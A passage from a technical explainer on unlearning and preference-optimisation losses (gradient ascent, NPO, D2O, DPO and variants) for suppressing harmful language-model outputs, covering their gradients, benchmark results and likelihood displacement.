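Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, did best at the sixth step when forgetting 1% of the data and then declined sharply. On the larger tasks, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. The comparison used each method's best pass, so gradient ascent failed the larger tasks even when stopped close to the best point. In practice, the developer would have to guess when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping time. NPO reached a plateau after several passes and stayed there.

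Forget quality falls even as gradient ascent keeps making the forgotten answers less likely, because a model that outputs gibberish does not resemble one that never saw these authors. The latter would still give plausible wrong answers. Some earlier methods deliberately maximised the distance from the original model on the text to be forgotten, but Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate distance worked better.

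The retain loss also helped with forgetting. On the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, while raising it further to 5 improved utility but reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The outputs fit this explanation, since models trained with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about forgotten authors in the usual format but with the wrong details.

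The models trained with DPO or on "I don't know" instead gave that answer, or something similar, to commonsense questions that had nothing to do with the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues accept that this might be tolerable for someone who only wants to prevent undesirable output, but it is a failure if the aim is to match the retrained model.

TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten facts, not whether it avoids harm. A fluent, false biography counts as a success on TOFU, but a similar answer to a question about mixing household chemicals could hurt someone, and most developers would prefer a refusal. The benchmark also has a definite set of facts to remove, whereas a harmful request can have far more harmful answers than any training set lists. The results are good evidence that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but weak evidence about which method makes a chatbot safer.

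Results on newer and smaller models are more mixed. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran TOFU on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a different overall score that combines removal of memorised text, privacy and utility. They call gradient ascent with a retain loss "gradient difference".

| Loss and optimiser | 1B, forget 5% | 1B, forget 10% | 3B, forget 5% | 3B, forget 10% |
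|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradient difference, AdamW | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gradient difference, Sophia | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference, SOAP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| NPO, AdamW | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| NPO, Sophia | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| NPO, SOAP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

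With AdamW, NPO was far ahead when forgetting 10% of the data, but on the smaller model it was no better than gradient difference when forgetting 5%. The proposed method changes how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update and leaves the loss unchanged. AdamW and Sophia scale each weight separately. A spectral update, which SOAP and two other methods approximate, treats a weight matrix as a whole and moves it equally far along each of the independent directions in its gradient. This improved gradient difference considerably. For NPO, Sophia achieved most of the same improvement without a spectral update, so the choice of optimiser seems to matter more there than the spectral idea.

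### Harmless words inside a bad response

NPO gives one weight to a whole response, so it lowers the probability of its ordinary words along with the objectionable ones. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports that model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten passes of NPO on TOFU's 5% task. Slower divergence did not prevent serious damage in this test. Zhang and colleagues' own results show a similar problem on the 10% task, where they needed a retain loss to keep most of the model's utility.

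The proposed repair starts by sorting the words of each response into unwanted and general ones. GPT-4 can do this, but a cheaper way is to hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill gaps in text, predict it from context. Words it predicts correctly count as general. He and Glass (2019) similarly exempted common words from their negative updates.

Utility still fell by 74% when NPO was applied only to the unwanted words. The general words lost probability even though no term in the loss targeted them, presumably because both kinds of word depend on the same weights. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on the general words, which the paper calls a preservation loss, slowed the decline.

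The last change replaces probabilities with logits in the NPO term.

L_LPL = −(2/β) E[ log σ(β · mean(z_ref − z)) ]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, z is the logit of an unwanted token, and the mean runs over the unwanted tokens in the response. Unlike NPO, this loss cannot reduce a token's probability by raising all the other logits. On the toy prompt, lowering only harmful A's logit by 0.40 leaves its probability at 0.50. The other three responses gain in proportion to their previous probabilities, so harmful B still rises to 0.25. The paper reports forget quality comparable to NPO's with much higher utility.

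This works well for a fictitious author's birthplace, which is only one or two words long. It is harder to apply to harmful responses, because a set of instructions can be dangerous even when every word in it is common and harmless by itself. Insults and slurs would be easier to mark.

### Negatives against the model's own responses

Distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) keeps human-labelled harmful responses but uses the model's own responses as the positive examples. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred responses in public datasets were often only slightly less harmful than the dispreferred ones, and that some were toxic themselves. A loss that raises the probability of these responses teaches the model some of the harm it is meant to remove. People find it easier to agree on what is bad, so Duan and colleagues kept only the labels for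 harmful responses.

For each prompt, the method samples K responses y₁ to y_K from the model and compares their average with the harmful response y_h.

L_D2O = −log σ( (β/K) Σᵢ Rᵢ − αR_h )

Each R is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model, as in NPO. The gradient pushes the harmful response's log-probability down with strength α and each sample's up with strength β/K, both multiplied by the weight σ(αR_h − (β/K) Σᵢ Rᵢ). This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the harmful response's log-probability falls relative to the samples'. The upward pushes also keep the model close to text it already produces fluently, and averaging over the samples reduces the effect of any one that is harmful.

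Duan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11 samples per prompt. Separate scoring models rated harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answer beat the original's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
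| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| D2O without samples (the NPO loss) | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO with the model's own samples as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

This is a more direct test of harm than TOFU, and the NPO loss did about as well as DPO on human-labelled pairs while using only half of each pair. Adding the model's own responses improved the results much more. D2O's MMLU score was 38.7, about the same as Alpaca's, and two human raters judged D2O less harmful than both Alpaca and DPO trained on the full dataset. However, helpfulness fell, and the harmfulness scores come from a model trained on the same family of data.

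The gradient ascent run seems to have changed the model very little, since its harmfulness, helpfulness and MMLU scores are all close to those of the untrained model. Duan and colleagues instead cite its poor result as a case of catastrophic unlearning.

The last row of the table matters most for the claim that negative labels are enough. The researchers sampled responses using instructions that told the model to behave morally. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09. An unaligned model's ordinary answers to harmful prompts are often harmful, and raising their probability counteracts the part of the loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers. D2O doesn't need people to write or label good answers, but it still needs good answers, which the model produced here with the help of the moral instructions.

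## Direct preference optimisation on safe and harmful pairs

In DPO, each training example is a prompt x with a safe response y_s and a harmful response y_h, so the loss can directly raise the probability of a replacement for the harmful response. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from reinforcement learning, rather than by adding a safe response to gradient ascent, which is why it contains a reference model and the constant β.

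### From a reward to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a reward r(x, y), a number that scores response y to prompt x. It then trains a model π to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the model's own responses, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, even where the scores are unreliable.

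The KL divergence here is the average of log π − log π_ref over the model's own responses. Substituting this and dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation.

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The two terms combine into log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives a probability distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π*.

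π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose both safe responses to the toy prompt have a reward of 1 and both harmful ones have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best model gives harmful A a probability of 0.45, harmful B 0.15, the partial help 0.30 and the refusal 0.10. With β = 0.1, it gives a harmful response about once in 5,500 replies. In both cases, harmful A remains three times as likely as harmful B, because responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

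The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the best model.

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

To model how people choose between two responses, they then used the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards.

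P(y_s preferred to y_h) = σ( r(x, y_s) − r(x, y_h) )

The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.88 when the safe response's reward is higher by 2. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Let R_s and R_h be the changes in the safe and harmful responses' log-probabilities from the reference model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, with the model in training replacing π*.

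L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β(R_s − R_h) ) ]

A developer can compute the direct preference optimisation loss from the log-probabilities that two models give to two responses, without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model, and every set of rewards that differ only in this way includes one of that form.

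The Bradley–Terry model suits data in which people sometimes disagree, because the rate of disagreement indicates how far apart the rewards are. People mostly agree on safety labels. If everyone prefers a refusal to weapon instructions, the implied difference in reward is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. This constraint is weak when labels are unanimous, because β sets no final distance from the reference model and affects only how fast the gradient shrinks as the model moves away from it.

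Rafailov and colleagues tested the derivation fairly directly in an experiment where GPT-2 Large wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO used the classifier's own scores. Their dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection (HH-RLHF), which contains 170,000 conversations, but GPT-4 judged the answers on helpfulness, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm.

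### The three parts of the gradient

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives the following.

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−β(R_s − R_h)) · [ ∇log π(y_s | x) − ∇log π(y_h | x) ]

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets raises the safe response's log-probability, as supervised fine-tuning would. The second term lowers the harmful response's log-probability, as gradient ascent on its loss would. The sigmoid in front scales both terms.

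The weight is one half at the start, when R_s and R_h are both zero, and it shrinks as the gap R_s − R_h grows. With β = 0.1 it falls to 0.12 at a gap of 20 nats, and with β = 0.5 it does so at 4 nats. If R_h exceeds R_s, the weight is above one half and rises towards 1 as the difference grows.

Without this weight, the update would simply be supervised fine-tuning on the safe response plus gradient ascent on the harmful one. Rafailov and colleagues report that such a version can make a language model degenerate. (The derivation in their appendix prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would give a pair more influence the better the model had learned it.)

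The weight in NPO depends only on how much probability the harmful response has lost. In DPO it depends on the gap between the safe and harmful responses, so if the safe response gains enough probability, the push against the harmful one can fade even though it is as likely as ever. The gap can also widen while both responses become less likely.

### The refusal against harmful A

On the toy prompt, the refusal is the preferred response, harmful A is the dispreferred one, and the learning rate times β is 1. The model's current probabilities appear in both log-probability gradients and cancel when one is subtracted from the other, leaving +1 for the refusal, −1 for harmful A and zero for the rest. Multiplying by the weight of one half gives changes of +0.5, −0.5 and zero.

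| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | After one DPO step | After one gradient ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Harmful B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Safe partial help | 0.15 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | +0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

DPO doubles the refusal's probability, whereas gradient ascent barely changed it. But harmful B still becomes more likely, even though DPO doesn't change its logit, because the sum of the exponentials falls from 20 to 15.9. The chance of a harmful reply drops from 80% to 71%, compared with 74% after the gradient ascent step.

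The difference grows with more training. With β = 1, five DPO steps change each of the two logits by 0.50, 0.27, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10 in turn. Harmful A then has a probability of 0.26, harmful B 0.29, the partial help 0.22 and the refusal 0.23. Five steps of gradient ascent took harmful B to 0.72, and five steps of NPO took it to 0.57.

The probability of harmful B still stays above its original 0.20 for about 70 steps, until the refusal and harmful A have swapped probabilities, with the refusal at 0.60 and harmful A at 0.05. The best model in the derivation would also have lowered the probability of harmful B, because harmful B has zero reward too. A single pair contains no information about that reward, so DPO, like gradient ascent, depends on other examples or on the shared weights to lower harmful B.

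### DPO, unlikelihood and ExMATE token by token

Some tokens occur in both the safe and the harmful response of a pair. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) analyses how three losses affect each token: DPO, unlikelihood training and ExMATE (exponential maximising average treatment effect). The last two combine ordinary training on the good response with a bounded penalty on the bad one. The analysis assumes that the model's next-token probabilities are almost the same at corresponding positions in the two responses.

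Where the two responses have different tokens, all three losses raise the good token and lower the bad one. They differ in how they treat the rest of the vocabulary and the shared tokens, and in how they behave at the end of training. In the table, β is the penalty strength in unlikelihood and ExMATE.

| Loss | Logits of tokens in neither response | Tokens in both responses | When the push on differing tokens ends |
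|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Almost unchanged | Rise while the bad response is more probable, then fall | When the bad response is negligible |
| Unlikelihood | Rise if the bad token's probability is above 1/(1 + β), otherwise fall | Mostly rise when improbable and fall when probable | When the good token is certain |
| ExMATE | Rise if the bad token's probability is above 1/β, otherwise fall | Rise while their probability is below 1/β | When the good token is certain |

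Tuan and Wang conclude that DPO only exchanges probability between the good and the bad token. This is true of the logits but not quite of the probabilities, since harmful B also gains probability on the toy prompt. A more important difference, shown in the last column, is that DPO stops raising the probability of the good response once the bad response has become negligible, even if the good response is still improbable. Unlikelihood and ExMATE keep raising it because they include a full supervised fine-tuning loss.

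DPO pushes up the probability of the good response and pushes down that of the harmful one, so the two pushes oppose each other on tokens the responses share. If both responses open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly because the context is identical. After the responses diverge, the same word can have different probabilities in its two contexts, and then the pushes cancel only partly. According to Tuan and Wang's analysis, the remainder lowers the probability of the shared words once the good response has become more probable than the harmful one.

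They tested the losses on two datasets. CausalDialogue, a set of conversations, is an extreme case of shared tokens, because the good and bad examples have the same reply and only slightly different preceding conversations. They trained T5 models of up to 738 million parameters for five passes over the data. They measured perplexity on the good examples and "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one. DPO's gradient was almost zero, and it ended with high perplexity and no agility. Unlikelihood improved agility but gave higher perplexity than plain fine-tuning, while ExMATE improved both agility and perplexity.

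Safety pairs are much more like those in HH-RLHF, where two different responses follow the same prompt. Tuan and Wang trained Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over HH-RLHF. DPO had by far the highest agility, but it raised perplexity considerably. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, though only by a small margin. GPT-4 then compared replies from the smaller models, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators who did the same task.

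| Comparison | First wins | Second wins |
|---|---|---|
| ExMATE against DPO | 47% | 40% |
| ExMATE against fine-tuning, then DPO | 32% | 36% |
| ExMATE, then DPO, against fine-tuning, then DPO | 56% | 38% |

DPO's disadvantage disappeared when developers applied it after supervised fine-tuning, the order Rafailov and colleagues intended. The best recipe used ExMATE in place of supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO.

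Neither perplexity nor agility is a good guide to the quality of replies. Perplexity here is calculated from the probability the model assigns to the dataset's preferred responses, and a model can assign them less probability while still writing good responses of its own. Agility is a difference between raw probabilities, which are tiny for any long response, so the shortest and most predictable responses probably dominate it. The GPT-4 comparison is therefore better evidence, and in it a combination of the losses did better than either one alone.

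### Training with only half of the loss

The DPO gradient splits into a positive part, which raises the probability of the preferred response, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of the dispreferred one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses this split to examine what each part contributes during training. The negative part is an inverted gradient multiplied by DPO's weight, so the study also shows what inverted-gradient training does within DPO.

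The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary conversations and then trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They collected each finished model's answers to held-out prompts. At each checkpoint, they estimated whether an update from each part of the loss alone would make those answers more or less likely. The estimate is the dot product of that part's gradient and the gradient of the prediction loss on the answers.

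On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from the helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the negative part moved it away, but these effects later reversed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

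A part that moves the model away from its final answers could be interfering with training or usefully restraining it. To find out which, the researchers ran two more experiments. In one, they used only the positive part during the early stage of training. In the other, they took a model from late in normal DPO training and continued training it with only the negative part. Both changes lowered the share of answers that a GPT-5.5 judge preferred to those of the fine-tuned model before DPO.

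Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each part restrains the other. There may be a simpler explanation, since they removed half of the training signal without strengthening the other half. The result still suggests that both halves are needed, at least for helpfulness, which is what these datasets and the judge measured. The researchers did not test pairs of safe and harmful responses.

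They also built a version of DPO that shifts its emphasis gradually from the positive part to the negative. On Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO won 72% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, while a range of these schedules won 84% to 88%. On Llama3-8B, DPO won 67% and the schedules won 70% to 78%. These results seem at odds with the removal experiments, because the schedule they selected for Qwen3-1.7B uses only the positive part for the first 100 steps and only the negative part after step 200, which nearly combines the two removals. The difference may be that the schedule doubles the weight of whichever part remains, or that it changes over gradually. The win rates are also not corrected for length, and Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

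### How developers make safety pairs

DPO teaches a model about safety only through the contrast between the two responses in each pair, because its loss contains no definition of harm. The choice of responses therefore matters a great deal. The toy prompt shows how much this choice can change a single step.

| Pair | Harmful A | Harmful B | Partial help | Refusal | All harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
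| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Refusal preferred to harmful A | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Refusal preferred to harmful B | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Partial help preferred to harmful A | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Using the less likely harmful response as the negative example wastes much of the training step, and the most likely harmful response even gains probability. This is a reason to take the harmful half of a pair from the model's own answers, which tend to have high probability. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, the developer samples both responses from the reference model and asks people which is better. When the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference.

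The last row shows the advantage of a safe response that is already fairly likely under the model. The same change in its logit shifts more probability because its probability starts higher.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe that uses both ideas. The team, at the video company Bilibili, trained a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning on fewer than 100,000 examples and then with DPO. They compared two ways of making safety pairs, both with the fine-tuned model's own answer as the dispreferred response. The preferred response was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the fine-tuned model gave when the system prompt instructed it to refuse.

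For a question about creating a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses and specifies what the model will not provide. Li and colleagues chose the model's refusals. They report that the human-written ones had high perplexity under the fine-tuned model, and that training towards them raised the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities.

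The weight DPO gives each pair offers a possible explanation. A human-written refusal differs from the model's harmful answer in phrasing as well as in whether it complies. If each token of a 50-token refusal becomes 1.8 times as likely, the refusal gains about 30 nats, and the model can achieve much of that by learning stock phrases. At β = 0.1, this gain alone cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.05, even if the harmful answer is as likely as before. Stock phrases that fit any question could also become more likely after harmless questions. When both responses come from the same model, their styles are similar, so they differ mainly in whether the model complies.

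The developer still has to check that the model's own answer is harmful. If the model already refuses a request, both answers in the pair are refusals, and training lowers the probability of an acceptable answer.

Li and colleagues made more than 100,000 DPO pairs, covering writing, instruction following and safety. For writing, they sampled several answers from the model and ranked them with a reward model. For instruction following, people built and labelled the pairs. They trained for a single pass over the data with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. The writing and instruction pairs probably also help preserve the model's ordinary answers, much as a retain loss does.

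On the team's own test of more than 300 prompts, scored out of 3, DPO raised the average from 2.295 to 2.318. Writing improved most, from 2.469 to 2.593, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. None of the five categories tests safety, and the report gives no refusal rates for the two kinds of pair. The team's preference for self-generated refusals is therefore a plausible judgement from practitioners, but the report has no numbers showing the size of the effect.

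The other main choice is the value of β. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 on the sentiment task, while Wang and colleagues and the Bilibili team both used 0.1. β also scales the whole gradient, but AdamW largely cancels a uniform change of scale, so in practice β mainly determines how far the gap between the safe and harmful answers must widen before the gradient shrinks. A low value widens the gap further, which can suppress a harmful answer more thoroughly but also moves the model further from the reference. With a high value, training soon concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

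### Variants of the loss

Standard DPO uses only which of the two responses is preferred, not by how much, so it treats a slightly rude answer the same as one that explains how to make a poison. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a required lead for the preferred response, Δ, which is larger when the two responses differ more in quality.

L_ODPO = −E[ log σ( β(R_s − R_h) − Δ ) ]

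With Δ = 2, the weight on a pair starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5, and at β = 0.1 it falls to 0.5 only once the gap has widened by 20 nats. Δ comes from human ratings or an automatic score, such as a toxicity classifier's. Amini and colleagues compared the two losses for steering a model away from toxic text, using 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 pairs. They looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the original model. With the two smaller datasets, all of these runs used the offset, and with the largest, 57% did. The advantage may shrink as the dataset grows, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

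Four other variants are in common use. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that gives the gap a target of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1, so training stops widening the gap at that point even when every label agrees. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) does not need pairs. Each response is labelled good or bad, and the loss compares its change in log-probability with an estimate of the model's overall drift from the reference. This suits a developer who has reports of harmful answers but no matching safe ones. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) drops the reference model and adds a term to the supervised fine-tuning loss that raises the odds of the good response relative to the bad one, so one stage of training replaces two. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model. It compares the two responses by their average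 log-probability per token, so that length does not inflate the gap, and requires the good one to lead by a fixed margin.

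## Where the removed probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the gap R_s − R_h. A pair in which the safe response has gained 5 nats and the harmful one has lost 15 therefore has the same loss as a pair in which the safe response has lost 10 and the harmful one has lost 30. The second case is an example of *likelihood displacement*, in which the preferred response becomes less probable during preference training even though its lead over the dispreferred one grows.

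DPO can make preferred responses much less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M with DPO on HH-RLHF and widened the average gap between preferred and dispreferred responses by 14.5 nats. The dispreferred responses lost 26.4 nats, but the preferred ones also lost 11.9, which made a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. Other text must have gained that probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this displacement benign when, for instance, probability moves from one refusal to another in different words, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse responses, such as from a refusal to an answer that complies.

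### Why a preferred response can fall

To first order, the upward and downward pushes of a DPO step change the preferred response's log-probability as follows.

Δ log π(y_s) ≈ ηc · ( ‖∇_s‖² − ⟨∇_s, ∇_h⟩ )

Here ∇_s and ∇_h are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, c is β times the pair's weight, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The first term is the direct effect of pushing the preferred response up. The second is a side effect of pushing the dispreferred response down, which also lowers the preferred response's probability when the two gradients are similar. That probability falls overall if the inner product exceeds the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. This is most likely when the preferred response is already probable, which makes its gradient short, and the dispreferred response is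 similar but less probable.

The toy prompt cannot produce this result because, with free logits, the bracket equals 1 − p_s + p_h, which is never negative. For the refusal against harmful A, it is 1.55. Razin and colleagues prove the same for a single pair of one-token responses in any model whose internal representation of the prompt stays fixed during training. So for a single pair, the cause must lie in representations that change during training and that different responses share.

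*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland that separates the factors in how training on prompt x changes the predictions for prompt x′.

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the gradient with respect to the training example's logits. K measures how much changing those logits also changes other logits through the shared weights, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. On the toy prompt, K has no effect because each logit moves independently.

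### How preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trace the carry-over to the model's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the *hidden embedding*. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own vector Wᵢ, its *unembedding*, and the token's logit is the inner product of h and Wᵢ.

zᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, h⟩

When DPO trains on a pair of single-token responses, it moves h in the direction W_s − W_h. This changes every token's logit by an amount that depends on how well the token's unembedding aligns with that direction. The same step also adjusts the unembeddings of the two tokens, which always favours the preferred one. Displacement occurs when the change in h has a larger effect than the change in the unembeddings.

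Suppose each unembedding has only two numbers. The first runs from denial to agreement, and the second measures emphasis. If "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1), then "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). The table shows what happens when h moves by twice this difference and the unembeddings stay fixed.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
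| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (−1.5, 1) | −3.5 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1.0 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so subtracting it removes more denial than adding "No" restores. The gap between the two tokens still widens by 2.5, as the loss requires. If the dispreferred token were "Yes", the direction would be (−2, 0), which raises both "No" and "Never".

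To test the idea on real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model on one-word answers, then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

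| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall in the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
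| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability only when the two tokens in the pair were similar, as the account predicts. But the effect was brief in OLMo-1B, the clearest case. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, although "No" was also among the three tokens that had gained most in half of the eight stable runs. By step 25, the separate token for "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained most. Most of the probability lost in the fall from 0.85 to 0.01 therefore probably went to the same word in another form. In Gemma-2B, "No" had gained most after five steps. With IPO, the variant of DPO that gives the gap a fixed target, the gain for "Yes" in OLMo-1B lasted longer and averaged 0.50 at step 25.

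The experiment is stronger evidence against some earlier explanations. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to many training examples or long responses, and to the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. But training on one pair of single-token responses caused it in a model with 8 billion parameters, and it also occurred in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

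Training on more examples can further reduce the probability of preferred responses. Razin and colleagues show that a preference pair for one prompt can make the preferred response to another prompt less likely, even when the two pairs share no responses. Training a model to prefer a response to one prompt tends to make that response more likely on similar prompts too, which lowers the probability of the responses preferred there.

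*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a different argument, in which the probability of preferred responses must fall. If these responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any movement away from the reference lowers their log-probability on average. The mathematics is sound, but real preferred responses are selected, often from other sources, and training has raised their probability in several experiments.

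### A similarity score for whole responses

In a longer response, every position has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred response's probability tends to fall when its embeddings resemble those of the dispreferred response, and to rise when its own embeddings resemble one another. Their analysis weights each similarity by a coefficient between −2 and 2. More than 69% of these coefficients were positive in their measurements, so they set them all to one to get the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score.

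CHES(y_s, y_h) = ⟨H_s, H_h⟩ − ‖H_s‖²

H_s is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H_h is the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is the bracket in the first-order formula with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means the two responses are similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. A developer can compute the score before training, with one pass of the model over the data.

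Almost all these embeddings have positive inner products with one another, so a long dispreferred response raises the score even if its content is different. A length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages.

Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred responses became much less probable in the highest-scoring group and more probable in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

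The theory behind the score treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and ignores the network that computes it. It also describes only the direction of change at a given moment. The score's success in ranking the groups is therefore stronger evidence for it than the derivation is.

### Refusals set against refusals

In the same study, Razin and colleagues tried to make two 2024 chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers sampled two responses from each model to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts.

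| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on the remaining prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no helpfulness objective that could explain the loss of refusals.

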